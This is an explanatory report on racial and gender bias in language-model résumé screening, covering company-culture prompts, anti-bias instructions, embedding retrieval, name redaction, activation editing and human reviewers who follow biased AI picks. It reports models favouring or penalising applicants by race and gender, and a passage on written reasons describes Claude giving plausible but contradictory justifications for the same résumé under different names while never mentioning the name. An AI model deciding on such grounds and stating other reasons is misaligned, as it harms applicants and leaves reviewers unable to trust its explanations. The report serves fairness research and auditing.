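The argument depends on the assumption that bias matters most when a decision is hard, and research on human recruiters gives this some support. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes research from Macquarie Business School in Australia in which 238 HR professionals made hiring choices. In complex scenarios, they selected disabled candidates 34% of the time, compared with a neutral rate of 50%. The shortfall was much smaller in simple scenarios.

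However, company values are often vaguer than the job description. Northgate says it values plain speaking, but a résumé alone doesn't show who speaks plainly, so the model's assessment would be a guess. Including values in the prompt could therefore bring back the ambiguity that a skills profile removes.

### The nearest comparisons

The Macquarie research also comes closest to comparing standard AI with AI configured around an employer's values. The standard tools focused on efficiency or technical criteria. The "inclusion-focused" AI prompted recruiters to focus on job-relevant competencies and raised fairness considerations as they decided. In complex decisions, recruiters who used the inclusion-focused AI were significantly more likely to select disabled candidates than those who used standard AI, and in some cases nearly twice as likely.

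Nearly doubling the rate does not necessarily make screening fairer. If the rate started at about 34%, doubling it would give about 68%, which is slightly further from 50%. According to Recouvreur, the researchers saw selection rates above the neutral level in some scenarios and warned of overcorrection.

The university's article doesn't name the model, quote its instructions or give the selection rate for each kind of AI. The results also concern what recruiters chose after receiving advice. The advice may have changed their minds even if the model judged applicants no differently, so the research is weak evidence of how a model would screen résumés alone.

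Models differ in how much they respond to company context. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) had Claude, GPT and Gemini score résumés with no company description, with a description of a multinational and with one of a startup. GPT's scores changed strongly with the company (*p* < 0.001), Gemini's changed only for the multinational (*p* = 0.038), and Claude's hardly changed. These are changes in overall scores, not in the gaps between groups, but they suggest that the same paragraph of values could reorder one model's shortlist and barely affect another's.

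### Adding Meta's culture page

Karvonen and Marks ran the most detailed experiment on company context, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took about 110 real résumés from IT applicants and gave each one Black and White, male and female names. The models acted as screening agents and decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of the four anti-bias instructions described earlier.

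The researchers built up the prompt in stages:

1. **Simple prompt.** The model received the task, an anti-bias instruction and the résumé, and answered yes or no.
2. **Company context.** The prompt now said that the job was a mid-level IT role at Meta in San Francisco, Palo Alto or Seattle. It included text from Meta's careers site, with values such as "Move fast" and "Focus on long-term impact", and told the model to keep them in mind.
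3. **Reasoning.** The model wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before its answer.
4. **Selectivity.** The prompt added that the company could interview only ten of more than 200 applicants, and that the model should accept only those in roughly the top 10%. (Ten out of 200 is 5%, so the rule is not quite consistent.)

The table shows the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions and rounded. Positive numbers mean the model favored Black applicants or women. The Claude columns show results for Claude 4 Sonnet in the first two rows and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last two.

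| Prompt | Claude, race | Claude, gender | Gemini 2.5 Flash, race | Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | GPT-4o, race | GPT-4o, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| With Meta's text | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| With Meta's text and reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| With Meta's text, reasoning and "top 10%" | 8 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Meta's text increased every gap in the second row. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias in the simple setting as minimal, which fits the racial gaps but not GPT-4o's four-point preference for women. They also conclude that reasoning eliminated the racial bias until the selectivity rule brought it back. That fits Gemini's results, but GPT-4o still had a racial gap of about four points with reasoning.

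A gap matters most under the strict rule, because few applicants advance. Under that rule, GPT-4o advanced about 16% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

No model came close to limiting its selection to the top 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced about 62% of applicants, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%. Each model received one résumé at a time, so it couldn't compare applicants to find the top 10%. An employer who wants ten people out of 200 would do better to have the model score everyone and then choose a cut-off based on the scores.

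### Choosing a better instruction did not solve the problem

The four anti-bias instructions produced very different results that the averages don't show, and none was best for every model. With Meta's text and no reasoning, GPT-4o had a racial gap of 1.3 points under the brief legal reminder, the smallest of its four results. Claude 4 Sonnet had a gap of 11.3 points under the same reminder, its largest.

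The legal warning by Tamkin and colleagues forbids discrimination in both directions, so it should suit models that favor Black applicants. With this warning, Mistral Small 24B, an open model, had a gap of 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other three instructions, but Gemini had a gap of 11 points. The detailed fairness framework also warns against favoring any race, but it had the largest average gap across the seven models that received Meta's text this way, at 8.5 points compared with 6.4 for the legal warning.

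Some of this variation is noise. Each result comes from about 220 to 240 Black-White pairs. If 15% of the pairs split, the margin of error is almost five points in either direction. An employer that tried four wordings on a sample this small and kept the one with the smallest gap could easily be choosing one that did best by chance.

### A stricter model has more room for bias

Meta's text also made the models reject more people. The table shows this for the four open models, with the racial gap again in points.

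| Model | Advanced, simple prompt | Advanced, Meta's text | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −1 | 10 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0 | 2 |

The two models that became much stricter developed the largest gaps. When a model advances nearly everyone, few applicants are near the cutoff, so a slight preference changes few decisions. A stricter standard puts more applicants near the cutoff, where the same preference can change the decision. The simple prompt may therefore have looked fair partly because the models applied a lower standard under it.

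A rough calculation shows how much this explains. With the simple prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet advanced 84.8% of Black applicants and 83.7% of White ones. On the logarithmic scale that Tamkin and colleagues used, the difference is

ln(0.848 / 0.152) − ln(0.837 / 0.163) ≈ 0.08.

With Meta's text, the rates were 72.1% and 63.2%, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds. If the preference had stayed at 0.08 while Claude became stricter, the gap would have grown to only about two percentage points. It grew to nine. Strictness therefore accounts for a small part of the change in this model, and the preference appears to have become stronger.

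### The written reasons gave no warning

Reading the model's explanations may not reveal bias on this scale. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o in settings where the models' decisions were significantly biased. They looked for keywords by hand and had GPT-4o review the explanations, but neither method found any mention of race or gender as a reason. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on the 63 résumés where the name had changed the decision.

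One pair of explanations shows how this can happen. Claude 4 Sonnet received the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)", and was told that only 20 of more than 200 applicants could get an interview. In both cases it noted about twenty years of IT experience, a military background and a résumé that could look more polished. It accepted Williams because her core skills were transferable and her experience made her worth interviewing "despite some format issues". It rejected Baker partly because of his "outdated resume format" and his mostly government and military experience.

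Each explanation is reasonable by itself, and a recruiter at Northgate would normally see only one of them. The contradiction appears only when someone runs the same résumé again under another name. Both explanations also cite Meta's culture, so company values can give a model more respectable reasons for its decisions without making those decisions more consistent.

### Inclusive wording and cultural fit

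The preference for Black applicants and women remained about the same size in all three commercial models when Karvonen and Marks deleted everything from the heading "Accessibility and engagement at Meta" onward in the text from Meta's culture page. They were testing whether the page's passages on people from varied backgrounds and the need for many different voices caused the preference, since a model might read these as a request to favor underrepresented groups. The preference also appeared with text from Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a job in Texas.

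The deletion removed the obvious diversity language but left phrases such as "Serve everyone" and "Give people a voice". Palantir's text also says that the company needs people with a wide range of backgrounds. A stronger test would use an invented company with values unrelated to people's backgrounds, since the name Meta may carry associations. Still, the result shows that an employer can't fix the problem just by cutting its diversity section.

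In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote 20 pairs of job postings, with the same job title within each pair. One posting used inclusive language, including phrases about equal opportunity and bias-aware evaluation, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Six small open models then rated how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate, from 1 to 10.

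| Candidate's stated race or ethnicity | Inclusive posting | "Cultural fit" posting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that cultural-fit language penalizes non-White candidates, because those candidates scored 1.57 to 2.20 points lower with the cultural-fit posting than with the inclusive one, while White candidates scored only 1.00 point lower. But non-White groups still scored slightly higher than White candidates with the cultural-fit posting, although Black candidates' lead shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. On average, then, the inclusive wording favored non-White candidates, and the cultural-fit wording made scores nearly equal. Mistral, however, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with the cultural-fit posting.

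The recruiter test had no neutral posting, so it can't show which of the two wordings moved the scores. The models also saw no résumé, only the candidate's race and a statement that the person was looking for work. Their task was to recommend a job to the candidate, which differs from screening applicants for an employer. A careers adviser might sensibly give a Black client a stronger recommendation for a company that says it welcomes underrepresented applicants. The study shows that wording can change how much race affects small models' recommendations, but the effect sizes probably don't carry over to résumé screening.

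### Why other audits found small gaps

*Minimal But Conditional* appears to contradict Karvonen and Marks, because it found that race and gender effects stayed very small even when the prompt included culture-fit language. A positive control confirmed that the three models responded to real differences in candidate quality. However, the paper also reports that the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

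Gao and colleagues also gave their fourteen models some company context, naming the employer, job title and location in each prompt. Most of the later models' gaps were under one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both this audit and the one by Karvonen and Marks, though possibly in slightly different versions. It favored Black applicants by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' audit and by 8 points in Karvonen and Marks's once the prompt contained Meta's text. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the two audits' results differ.

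The comparison also rules out some simpler explanations. Gao and colleagues' prompts named large, well-known employers, so naming a company is not enough to produce a large gap. The prompts gave a job title but no list of requirements, so leaving out the job description is not enough either. Strict screening is also not enough, because Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about a quarter of the applicants in their study and showed no reliable racial gap, although it did favor women.

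That leaves the long culture text, the anti-bias instruction and the way the résumés signaled identity. Meta's text was several hundred words long and took the place of the usual job description. In the Williams and Baker example, Claude listed alignment with Meta's culture among the job requirements for Williams. Adding a sentence about cultural fit to a proper job description is a much smaller change.

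The anti-bias instruction may also interact with the culture text. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's experiment included such an instruction, while Gao and colleagues' prompt did not. A warning about discrimination, combined with pages about openness and opportunity, might signal to the model that the employer is worried about rejecting minority applicants. This is speculation, but it would explain why the preference always went in the same direction. It would also mean that the instruction and the culture text can work against each other.

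Different identity cues are another possible cause. The Williams and Baker résumés gave pronouns and an email address as well as a name, while Gao and colleagues changed only names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the bias they found depended on the cue.

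An experiment could separate these explanations by testing all sixteen combinations of four prompt elements: an anti-bias instruction, a culture text, a list of job requirements and a selectivity rule. Comparing the results on the same model and résumés would show whether culture text causes bias by itself or only alongside another element. The experiment would also include the unconfigured model, which Karvonen and Marks left out. So far, their results show that adding culture text to an anti-bias prompt can increase bias, but they don't show that it usually does.

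### Job descriptions and fixed criteria

Detailed job requirements should leave less room for bias than vague values do. *Integrating Agentic AI with ERP Systems for Project Based Recruitment*, a student project at Aalborg University in Denmark, found that at the retrieval stage, searching for résumés with a full job description produced less gender bias than searching with a job title alone. This is probably because embedding models strongly associate titles such as "nurse" or "engineer" with gender, and a few hundred words about the actual work weaken that association.

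The benefit may not extend to a model that gives scores. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores favored women and penalized Black men whether the prompt contained a full job posting or only a job title. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that most of their scenarios lacked a detailed job description, so we don't know whether adding one would have prevented the gaps that Meta's text produced.

A longer description also gives its wording more opportunity to affect the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared postings full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with others that used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women's average score was 6.72 with the competitive postings and 7.53 with the collaborative ones. Men's scores were 6.85 and 7.11, a change small enough to be due to chance. The change for women was almost as large when the models received the description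 without the job title, and it disappeared when they received only the title. The researchers tested the changes for women and men separately but didn't test whether the two changes differed, which weakens the evidence that wording affects women's scores more than men's.

Unlike a job description, a fixed rubric sets the weight of each criterion in advance. Northgate's rubric might give up to three points for payroll experience, three for spreadsheet skills and four for database queries, with a short definition of what earns each point. The model would then score each criterion separately, and ordinary software would add up the scores.

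Committing to hiring criteria in advance can reduce bias in human evaluators. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief, some with more formal education and others with more street experience. People tended to rate whichever strength the male applicant had as more important for the job. When they committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

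Claude's treatment of Williams and Baker appears to follow a similar pattern. It identified much the same strengths and weaknesses in both, but counted the weaknesses against only Baker. A rubric would have set the weight of those weaknesses beforehand. The model could still give Williams three points and Baker two for the same experience, but an auditor could see which line of the rubric they were scored differently on.

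Stated criteria don't guarantee equal scores. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models judged applicants against criteria based on Japanese corporate norms, and four still favored women significantly. The study had no condition without the criteria, so they may have reduced the gap without closing it. Giving the model a more expert role didn't remove bias in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, where the model estimated higher salaries for men both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert.

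### Filling a gap or matching the team

A description of the team can push the model in two opposite directions. Northgate's profile directs the model toward database queries, a skill that the present members lack. Suppose the profile said instead:

> The payroll team's five members are a close group. Most of them joined from the same graduate program, and they often go cycling together. The team needs someone who will fit in.

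This version rewards similarity to the people Northgate has already hired. If they are mostly young White men from two colleges, applicants who resemble them will gain points for their hobbies and education. A model with no racial bias of its own can produce this result just by following the description.

Human recruiters do something similar. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite research by the sociologist Lauren Rivera, who found that interviewers at elite professional firms favored candidates who shared their leisure activities and style of self-presentation. The firms called this organizational fit, but it disadvantaged candidates from less privileged backgrounds. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) warns that relying too much on culture fit in automated hiring creates the same risks of uniformity and discrimination.

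Even a profile about skills can become the second kind if it describes current employees, because their names, ages, colleges and career histories give the model a pattern to match. A safer profile lists the team's tasks, the skills it has and the skills it lacks, without saying who has which skills.

An auditor could test such a profile fairly simply by running the same paired résumés through an unconfigured model, a model with a skills-gap profile and a model with a "fit in" profile, then comparing the callback gaps and impact ratios. The audit should also follow what happens after selection, because a model could choose men and women equally often and still give them different work. *Once Upon a Team* (2026), which looks for bias when models assemble software teams, records both which candidates a model selects and what task it assigns to each.

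### When a fair process selects unequally

A skills profile can also create a disparity even if it removes any influence of the name. Suppose Northgate needs database skills and therefore requires a particular certificate. It has 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. In group A, 40% hold the certificate, compared with 25% in group B, perhaps because the course is expensive. The model advances only the applicants who have it, which means 80 from group A and 50 from group B.

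Group A then has 80 successful applicants and group B has 50. The impact ratio is

0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625,

which is far below 0.8. Like the rule about employment gaps in the earlier example, this one would pass a paired audit with a callback gap of zero, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change whether it lists the certificate. An anti-bias instruction would make no difference, because the model is already ignoring race and gender.

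If people without the certificate can't do the work, the disparity reflects a real difference in who is currently qualified. But Northgate's team needs someone who can write database queries, and the certificate is only one way to show that skill. Some applicants without it may have learned the skill at work.

Suppose instead that the profile requires the skill itself, and that 30% of the applicants without the certificate in each group can demonstrate it. The model then advances 58% of group A (40% plus 30% of the remaining 60%) and 47.5% of group B (25% plus 30% of the remaining 75%). The impact ratio rises to 0.82, just above the threshold. The callback gap in the paired audit is still zero, so an employer that ran only that test would have no reason to prefer the second profile to the first.

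## What can a prompt not correct, and what else has been tried?

A prompt can't help applicants who never reach the language model. It also does little about résumé details that hint at race or gender, or about scores that change from one run to the next. Editing the model's internal numbers has worked better in experiments, but an employer can do that only with a model it can run and alter itself. Removing names is much easier and works at every stage, although other details often reveal the applicant's identity. Human reviewers, the usual safeguard, tend to follow biased recommendations.

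### Applicants who never reach the prompt

Northgate's embedding model drops 350 of the 400 applicants before the language model receives any policy text. To measure how much a name matters at this stage, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant put distinctively Black or White first names on 525 synthetic résumés and 1,175 real ones, always with the surname Williams. They ranked the résumés against 154 job posts, changed the names on the shortlisted ones to suggest another race or gender, and counted how many fell off the shortlist. When the shortlist held only five résumés, 46% fell off on average. Across all the shortlist lengths tested, the average was about 32% for the synthetic résumés and 25% for the real ones, whether the new name changed race or gender.

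Much of this is instability rather than bias. Replacing one White woman's name with another's pushed out résumés about as often. With mistral-embed, one of the four models, deleting the line breaks pushed out 73% of the top five.

A difference between the two directions of a name swap is better evidence of bias, because instability alone would affect both equally. In one test of mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's pushed out 63% of the top résumés, while the opposite change pushed out 28%. With the same model, White men were the largest group in the top 10% for 56 of 77 job posts, and White women for four. With Cohere's embedding model, however, White women were the largest group for 37 posts and Black men for three. Two employers with identical policies could therefore exclude different people only because they used different embedding models.

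For a single job post, these preferences were usually too small to distinguish from chance. On average across the models, the top résumés differed significantly from an even split in 3.7% of posts. When the researchers pooled the résumés by occupation, the share rose to 31%, mostly because larger samples make small preferences easier to detect.

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that most of the bias in their pipeline comes from retrieval, but they measured bias differently in retrieval and in the written summaries. For the summaries, they counted how often a statistical test found a difference in features such as tone or reading ease, which happened in about 10% of tests for race and 1% for gender. Those rates can't be compared directly with the 32% rate of exclusion in retrieval. Still, being excluded is plainly worse for an applicant than getting a slightly less flattering summary.

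Could Northgate's policy text work at the retrieval stage? Many embedding models take no instructions at all. Those that do, like the three that Wilson and Caliskan tested, usually take one alongside the job description and leave the résumés as they are. If every list of numbers is first scaled to length 1, the difference in similarity between two versions of a résumé, *r*₁ and *r*₂, is

score difference = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) · *p*,

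where *p* is the list for the job description. An instruction changes *p*, but the effect of the name is in *r*₁ − *r*₂, which stays the same. The score difference disappears only if the new *p* happens to be at right angles to it, and there is no particular reason why "ignore gender" would have that result. Embedding models place texts on similar topics close together, so an instruction that mentions gender might even favor résumés that mention women's organizations. This is a prediction, since no published experiment appears to have tried anti-bias text on an embedding model.

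A simpler option for Northgate is to lengthen its shortlist. This would help because the models dropped fewer résumés as the lists grew, although every model still dropped more than 12% at the most lenient setting. With only 400 applicants, Northgate could also skip retrieval and have the language model score everyone, so that its anti-bias instruction would at least apply to all of them.

### Gender without the name

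Even when a model receives the instruction, the résumé may reveal gender in ways that are hard to name in a prompt. *Automating Inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested how models write and screen résumés. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) preregistered a plan to tell a model that the job seeker is a woman, that the job seeker is a man, or nothing about gender.

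Researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). They then removed direct references to gender and ran the text through a classifier, which identified the intended gender 81% of the time. Guessing between two genders would be right about half the time, so the remaining wording still carried a lot of information about gender.

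These clues came from models that were given a gender and invented a career to match it. A real applicant's work history leaves less room for stereotypes. Bot Mutiny reports that supplying more specific education and experience reduced some of the differences in the generated text. But many applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, so some real résumés will contain the same clues. Applicants may have good reason to use chatbots, since both platforms tested by Privacy International preferred the ChatGPT version of a résumé.

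A classifier trained to find gender shows that the information is there, but a screening model may not use it. In the screening part of the study, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but there were gaps in particular occupations. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and commented on the study for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), compares the models to a mirror of the labor market. The models penalized women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men.

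The differences were small. Scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, and recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 a month on a $5,000 salary. These differences could still affect who passed the first screen, and in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass.

Carrasco Farré recommends auditing one occupation at a time, because opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out in the total. Suppose an employer hires mechanics and dental assistants, and the same number of men and women apply for each job, with equal totals for the two jobs. Its model advances 40% of men and 35.2% of women who apply as mechanics, and the reverse for dental assistants. Overall, 37.6% of each gender advance, so the impact ratio is 1, although it is 0.88 within each job.

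Instructing the model to be neutral left much of the bias in place, and instructing it to favor women changed scores by more than 20%, many times the gap the instruction was supposed to close. Even a much weaker instruction to favor women would be wrong for a company that recruits for many kinds of job, because it would shrink the gap for mechanics and widen it for dental assistants.

The bias does not always reverse between occupations, however. All the models Rozado tested favored women overall, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher even in jobs with few women. The Bocconi results varied by model and by whether the researchers stated the applicant's gender or signaled it with a name. An employer therefore can't predict from the occupation alone which gender its model will favor.

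### Race from a college or a club

Northgate instructs the model not to infer protected traits from schools or clubs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested how well models avoid doing this. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymized résumés, saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. The prompt contained Meta's culture text and an anti-bias instruction.

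The open models favored applicants connected with the historically Black colleges, as they had favored applicants with Black names. The largest gap was 7.6 percentage points across this test and another that used General Motors' culture text and a strict selection rule.

The colleges differ in more than the race of their students. Georgetown and Emory are more selective, so prestige alone would probably have favored their graduates. But Morehouse admits only men, so part of any difference between Morehouse and Emory could be a response to gender. Karvonen and Marks's best evidence that race caused the gap is that it shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using different text.

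Clubs and awards also affect the retrieval stage. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a language model add awards, volunteering and organizations to fit each applicant's supposed race and gender. In one example, Latoya Williams, a Black woman, mentored girls through Black Girls Code and belonged to a Black students' association. When they changed a White applicant to a Black one, the exclusion rate was 16 points higher if they changed these activities as well as the name than if they changed only the name. When they changed a Black applicant to a White one, the difference was only three points. The new activities may also have been more or less relevant to the job, so these results don't isolate the effect of race. They do show that an audit that changes only names can miss much of what affects a ranking.

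### Scores that change on their own

A third problem, which affects applicants of every background, is that the same CV can get different scores. Privacy International found this on both recruitment platforms it tested. The investigators sent the same CV to ten copies of a listing. They also sent ten identical candidates to a single listing, in case the software treated duplicates differently, and repeated the test with a legal job instead of a technical one. Both platforms showed automated scores by default but explained little or nothing about how they calculated them.

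An instruction can raise or lower a model's scores, but it doesn't remove the randomness in how the model generates them. Running the model several times can help. Suppose Northgate's pass mark is 7, and one applicant scores 7 on 80% of runs and 6 on the rest. A single run rejects this applicant one time in five. If Northgate ran the model nine times and went with the majority, the risk would fall to about 2%. For an applicant who passes on 60% of runs, the risk would fall only from 40% to about 27%.

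Repeated runs don't remove bias. If a name lowers an applicant's score by half a point on average, the average of nine runs will also be half a point too low. Nor do repeated runs help with the instability of embedding models, which give practically the same numbers each time they receive the same text. Their instability comes from changes to the text, such as an extra typo.

Random variation need not favor any group, but it makes bias harder to detect. Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs finds that the model advances only the White-named applicant in 40 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 20. McNemar's statistic is (20 − 1)² / 60 ≈ 6.0, which is above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. Now suppose random variation adds 50 pairs to each count. The difference is still 20 pairs, but the statistic falls to (20 − 1)² / 160 ≈ 2.3, which is not significant. The model is just as biased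 as before, but the employer would need a larger audit to detect the bias.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Activation editing is meant to make information about race or gender unavailable to a model, rather than instructing the model not to use it. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation, which it updates in a series of layers. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in which these numbers can shift. Shifting an activation one way along the gender direction makes it more like those the model produces for men, and shifting it the other way makes it more like those for women.

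Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing, which works in four steps:

1. **Average each group.** They ran text from Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic dataset through the model, some of it about Black people and some about White people, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer. Call the two averages *r*₊ and *r*₋. They did the same for men and women.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its usual spread, *σ*, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. This stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating. They then scaled the result to length 1, which gives the direction *u*.
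3. **Find the midpoint.** The position of an activation along the direction is its product with *u*. The neutral target, *b*, is halfway between the positions of the two averages: *b* = ½(*r*₊ · *u* + *r*₋ · *u*).
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** While the model screens a résumé, software replaces each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

The software subtracts one such correction for race and another for gender, at every word and in every layer.

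Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose one group's average is (4, 3), the other's is (1, −1), and every number has a spread of 1. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 4.8 and −0.2 along this direction, and their midpoint is 2.3. A résumé with activation *v* = (5, 2) lies at 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, which is 2.3 too far toward the first group. Subtracting 2.3 × *u* gives (3.62, 0.16), which lies at the midpoint.

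Every other activation also ends up at 2.3 along this direction, so the direction no longer distinguishes the groups. The method does not change differences at right angles to it, and relies on these to represent the applicant's experience and skills. When the method corrects for both race and gender, the result is exact only if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, each correction slightly alters the other's result.

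In early trials, Karvonen and Marks used a cruder method, setting the position to zero. This worked for two of the models but made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. Zero may be far from any value a model normally produces, whereas the midpoint lies between two values it regularly produces.

### Results and costs of editing

The edits reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. In some of these tests, the same models had shown gaps of around ten points despite an anti-bias instruction. The edits worked with Meta's and General Motors' culture text and with a strict selection rule. They also worked in the college test, even though the researchers had found the race direction without using any college names. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which Karvonen and Marks cite, cut racial bias in two small models by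 only about half and carried over poorly from one prompt to another.

To check for damage, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to one decimal place, with the largest loss first.

| Model | Loss in points | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
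| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B had the two largest racial gaps with Meta's text, but after editing, one lost almost nothing and the other lost nearly four points. The loss therefore depends more on the model than on how much bias there is to remove. In settings where the models showed little bias, editing changed the average share of applicants they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points.

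Neither check shows whether an edited model still recognizes the better applicant. An exam score measures general knowledge, and a model could accept the same share of applicants but choose worse ones. A test like the one by Castleman and colleagues, in which one résumé is better by design, would measure this directly.

The larger obstacle is that an employer using Claude, GPT or Gemini can't reach the model's activations, because it only sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Karvonen and Marks edited only the four open models, so their results don't show whether editing would remove the gaps they found in the commercial ones. A developer could apply the edits, and so could a software vendor that builds its product on an open model. To make the edits itself, Northgate would have to run an open model on its own or rented hardware and find someone able to modify it.

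The method also corrects bias only for traits it has directions for. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female, and did not test age, disability or pregnancy. Age would be especially difficult, since a direction that separates older from younger applicants might also separate experienced from inexperienced ones. The method also would not correct a neutral rule with unequal effects, such as Northgate's certificate requirement.

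### Removing names

Name redaction needs no access to the model, because it changes the résumé. It is also one of the few remedies that can work at retrieval. If every résumé carries the same placeholder, the applicant's name can't affect its rank. Redaction removes a preference in either direction, so the employer doesn't need to know which group its model favors.

Removing names is guaranteed to work in a paired audit that changes only names, like the Japanese study by Hoffstedde and colleagues, because it makes the paired applications identical. But when Gaebler and colleagues studied real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, removing names and pronouns barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups. Some of those differences may reflect qualifications, which redaction isn't supposed to change.

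An employer could go further and remove proxies as well, but each further step hides more of what the applicant has done.

| What the employer removes | What it hides | What the employer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Name, pronouns, photo and email address | The plainest signs of race and gender | Almost nothing relevant to the job |
| Clubs, awards and volunteering | Signs of race, gender, religion or disability | Evidence of leadership and achievement |
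| College names | Race or gender, where a college mainly serves one group | Some evidence about education |
| Graduation dates | Most of the evidence of age | Little, if the work history remains |
| The applicant's own wording | Subtler signs, like those in the Bocconi résumés | The applicant's account of the work |

The redaction in the first row is worth doing in almost every case, but software has to find every copy of the name, including those in email addresses, web links and file names. Redacting the items in the other rows can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the disability experiment by Glazko and colleagues, the applicant's CV was stronger because it listed an extra leadership award and scholarship. Deleting everything connected with disability would have protected the applicant from GPT-4's bias, but it would also have removed the award and scholarship.

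Replacing details is often better than deleting them. "President of the Society of Women Engineers" could become "president of a professional engineering society", which keeps the leadership role and removes the reference to gender. A language model could do this, but it might also change the emphasis, so Northgate would need to check that equally qualified men and women fare equally well afterwards. The last row of the table would need the most rewriting and carries the most risk.

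Rozado concludes that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment, and that employers should still monitor results by group. But an employer that deletes all information about race and gender can't calculate an impact ratio. Northgate could ask applicants to report these traits voluntarily, store the answers where neither the model nor the recruiters can see them, and match them to the decisions only for an audit.

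### Human reviewers

Employers often describe human review as the final protection against a biased model. In one survey, 80% of organizations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington. Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues tested this protection in a 2025 experiment with 528 US participants recruited online.

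Each participant chose applicants for jobs drawn from a set of 16, ranging from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. For each job, the participant received a description and five résumés and picked three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, included to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Names and roles in organizations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signaled race.

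Participants made four rounds of choices, first with no AI recommendation and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The recommendations appeared to come from a language model, but the researchers had set them in advance to control the amount of bias.

The reviewers in this experiment were supposed to check the AI's recommendations, but they adopted its bias. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preference, whichever group it favored. When it was severely biased and recommended applicants of only one race, they followed its picks about 90% of the time.

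The experiment was in some ways a hard test for reviewers, because the four main applicants were equally qualified and the only reason to overrule the AI was the pattern of race across the whole list. Professional recruiters with more at stake might look more carefully, though they might also be in more of a hurry. The team took the moderate level of bias from its 2024 study of embedding models, which favored White names much more consistently than recent general-purpose models have favored any group. A gap of one or two points would be even harder to notice, since no single shortlist would reveal it.

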